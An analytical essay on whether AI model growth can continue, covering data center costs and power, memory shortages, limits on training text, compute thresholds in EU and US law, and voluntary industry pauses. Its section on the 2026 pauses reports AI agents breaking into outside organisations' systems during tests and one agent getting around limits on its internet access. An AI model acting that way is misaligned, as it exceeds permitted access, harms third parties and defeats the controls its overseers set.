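Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $41 billion, about two thirds of it for computing equipment. He expects American companies to complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032. Including spending on projects that finish after 2032, this would take about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6 percent of national output a year, making it a larger investment boom than those that built America's canals, railroads and highways.

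He estimates that a 200-megawatt site uses as much electricity as 170,000 average American households. At that rate, 183 gigawatts would supply about 156 million households, more than the country has. This assumes that the data centers run at full power all the time, but it shows why companies may be unable to build everything they have planned.

Connecting a gigawatt data center to the grid can take longer than building it, which takes about two years. Connections can take years in northern Virginia and as long as ten years in parts of Europe, according to Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*. Some American projects plan to generate their own electricity instead, but that also involves delays. JPMorgan found in late 2025 that gas turbines took three to four years to arrive and nuclear plants usually took more than ten years to build.

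Kapteyn warns that public hostility to data centers could also delay some spending, and Key4biz interprets the American midterm elections as a sign that voters want stricter rules on data centers.

A power shortage would slow the growth of computing but not stop it, because more efficient chips get more work out of the same electricity. It would affect model size much as a chip shortage would. A company that cannot get more electricity can serve more people by using fewer active parameters per token. It can also train its largest models where power is easier to get, since training does not have to happen near users.

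### Memory

Memory limits model size more directly than power does, because even inactive experts take up memory. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use, and Key4biz reports that manufacturers have already sold almost all the AI memory they expect to make in 2027 and 2028. UBS warned in mid-2026 that memory prices could rise 30 to 40 percent in a single quarter.

An eight-chip B200 server has about 1.44 terabytes of memory. DeepSeek V4-Pro takes up 0.8 terabytes, which leaves 0.64 for users' conversations. A model half that size would leave 1.04 terabytes. If each conversation needed the same amount of memory with either model, the server could hold about 60 percent more of them at once. A company can buy another server when memory is plentiful, but during a shortage, adding parameters to a model reduces the number of customers it can serve at once.

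Developers have other ways to save memory, such as storing each parameter in fewer bits, making the record of each conversation more compact, or serving many people from one copy of a large model spread over many chips. The shortage is therefore more likely to stop companies from adding experts than to make them remove many, but it weakens the case for the very sparse models that have raised total parameter counts since 2025.

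Orders placed years ahead also favour the largest buyers. A hyperscaler that has reserved its memory for 2028 can still plan a larger model, while a smaller developer may have to design its model around whatever it can rent. The shortage could therefore hold back the typical model more than the largest one.

### Text

The best-known estimate, from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), is that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure allows for differences in quality and for training on the same text more than once. The researchers expected developers to be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if past trends continued.

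DeepSeek's models give a rough check. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and, sixteen months later, V4-Pro on 33 trillion. At that rate of growth, a DeepSeek model would need 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2029. Much of DeepSeek's training text may already be synthetic or repeated, so this is a better guide to the demand for text than to when the supply will run out.

A shortage of text would limit one use of computing, but it would probably make models larger. In the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, if the amount of text D cannot grow, any extra training compute has to go into more active parameters N. A model trained on 300 trillion tokens, with V4-Pro's ratio of text to active parameters, would have about 450 billion active parameters. The loss formula gives it these terms:

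| Change to the model | Size term | Text term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.043 | 0.011 |
| Five times the active parameters | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Unlimited text | 0.043 | 0 |

Making the model five times as large lowers the loss by about 0.018, more than unlimited text would. The formula comes from far smaller dense models, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, developers have trained recent models on so much text for their size that making models larger is the obvious way to seek further gains once text runs out. The main reason not to build the larger model would still be the cost of running it.

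Synthetic data could relieve the shortage, but generating it takes more computing. Training a model with N parameters takes 6N FLOP per token. If a model of the same size writes the text, generating each token takes another 2N FLOP, which adds a third to the total. If only one token in ten is good enough to keep, each useful token takes 20N FLOP to generate and 6N to train on, more than four times the computation of training alone.

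Synthetic data works best where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. It cannot supply new facts about the world, and Karpathy warned that text written by models may lack variety. Synthetic data can still extend the supply of training text beyond what is on the web, but producing it requires more chips, which may also be scarce.

### The case for continued growth to 2030

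Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined four limits together: electricity, chip manufacturing, data, and the delays that arise when a huge number of chips work on one model. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute estimated for GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits. Developers could ease the electricity limit by spreading a training run over several sites, and the data limit by adding images, video and synthetic text.

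The report assessed what would be possible, not what anyone would choose to pay for. It put the investment needed for such a run at hundreds of billions of dollars. The companies have since committed to spending of that size, and as of its November 2026 page, Epoch AI still expects the trends in computing, power and cost to continue through 2030.

Meta's Hyperion data center should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. If every chip worked on one model for 90 days at 40 percent of full speed, the run would total about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 17 times as much. With growth of five times a year, developers would reach that size in under two years, by about the end of 2029. If spending stayed flat and only the chips improved, it would take about seven years.

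The forecast for 2030 is therefore consistent with the largest known construction plan, but it depends on funding. Physical limits may cause delays of a year or two in some places, while lenders and shareholders could delay the forecast training run until the mid-2030s.

### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws apply to AI models based on how much compute their training took, but they require reports and safety work, not smaller models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including compute used to generate synthetic training data. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

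The threshold is no longer very high. By the six-operations rule, V4-Pro's main training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, and later training could easily have pushed the total above it. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose such a risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and has similar requirements.

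None of these three laws caps training compute or the number of parameters. Compute would be a poor way to cap size in any case, as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP can produce very different models:

| Training text per active parameter | Active parameters |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens (Chinchilla) | about 910 billion |
| 670 tokens (V4-Pro) | about 160 billion |

The second model could have about 9 trillion parameters in total if its experts were as sparse as Kimi K3's. A developer could also stay under the threshold by using less text instead of fewer parameters.

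Few developers are likely to limit the size of a training run just to avoid the reports. At the prices assumed earlier for V4-Pro, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $120 million to $550 million, and a company with that much to spend can also pay for the reports. Fines under the European law can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, but developers can avoid them by carrying out these duties, however large the model.

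These laws also do not require a general model to be explainable. European developers must document a model's design, including its number of parameters, and give that information to regulators on request. This reduces secrecy, at least towards regulators, but does not make the model's workings easier to understand.

Rules requiring explanations apply to particular uses. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system and seriously affect them, such as credit decisions. American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons. These rules give a bank a good reason to use a scorecard instead of a language model for loan decisions, but don't give OpenAI or Google a reason to make a frontier model smaller.

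### The pauses of 2026

AI companies restricted some of their own work in 2026 after a series of security incidents. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. It later put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause on other work in which its most capable models used tools, including training.

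Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It then stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These pauses restricted what models could do during training and testing. Reinforcement learning changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number, so pausing it does not make the model smaller. The pauses were also short relative to the pace of growth. If training compute grows fivefold a year, two weeks without growth would leave it about 6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. A six-month halt would leave it 55 percent lower, but developers could use the time to stockpile chips.

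In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate their pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outside evaluators may find reasons to delay a model, but neither company agreed to limit compute or model size.

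Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that is an even weaker limit on growth. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. President Trump, who also signed it, has promised never to "stifle" AI.

A binding cap on training compute would have a much larger effect than any of these measures. Training compute would stop growing, while use of the models could continue to rise. Developers would have good reason to train models with fewer active parameters on more text, as they did after ChatGPT's release. They could still add experts, which take hardly any extra training compute, so total parameter counts might keep growing.
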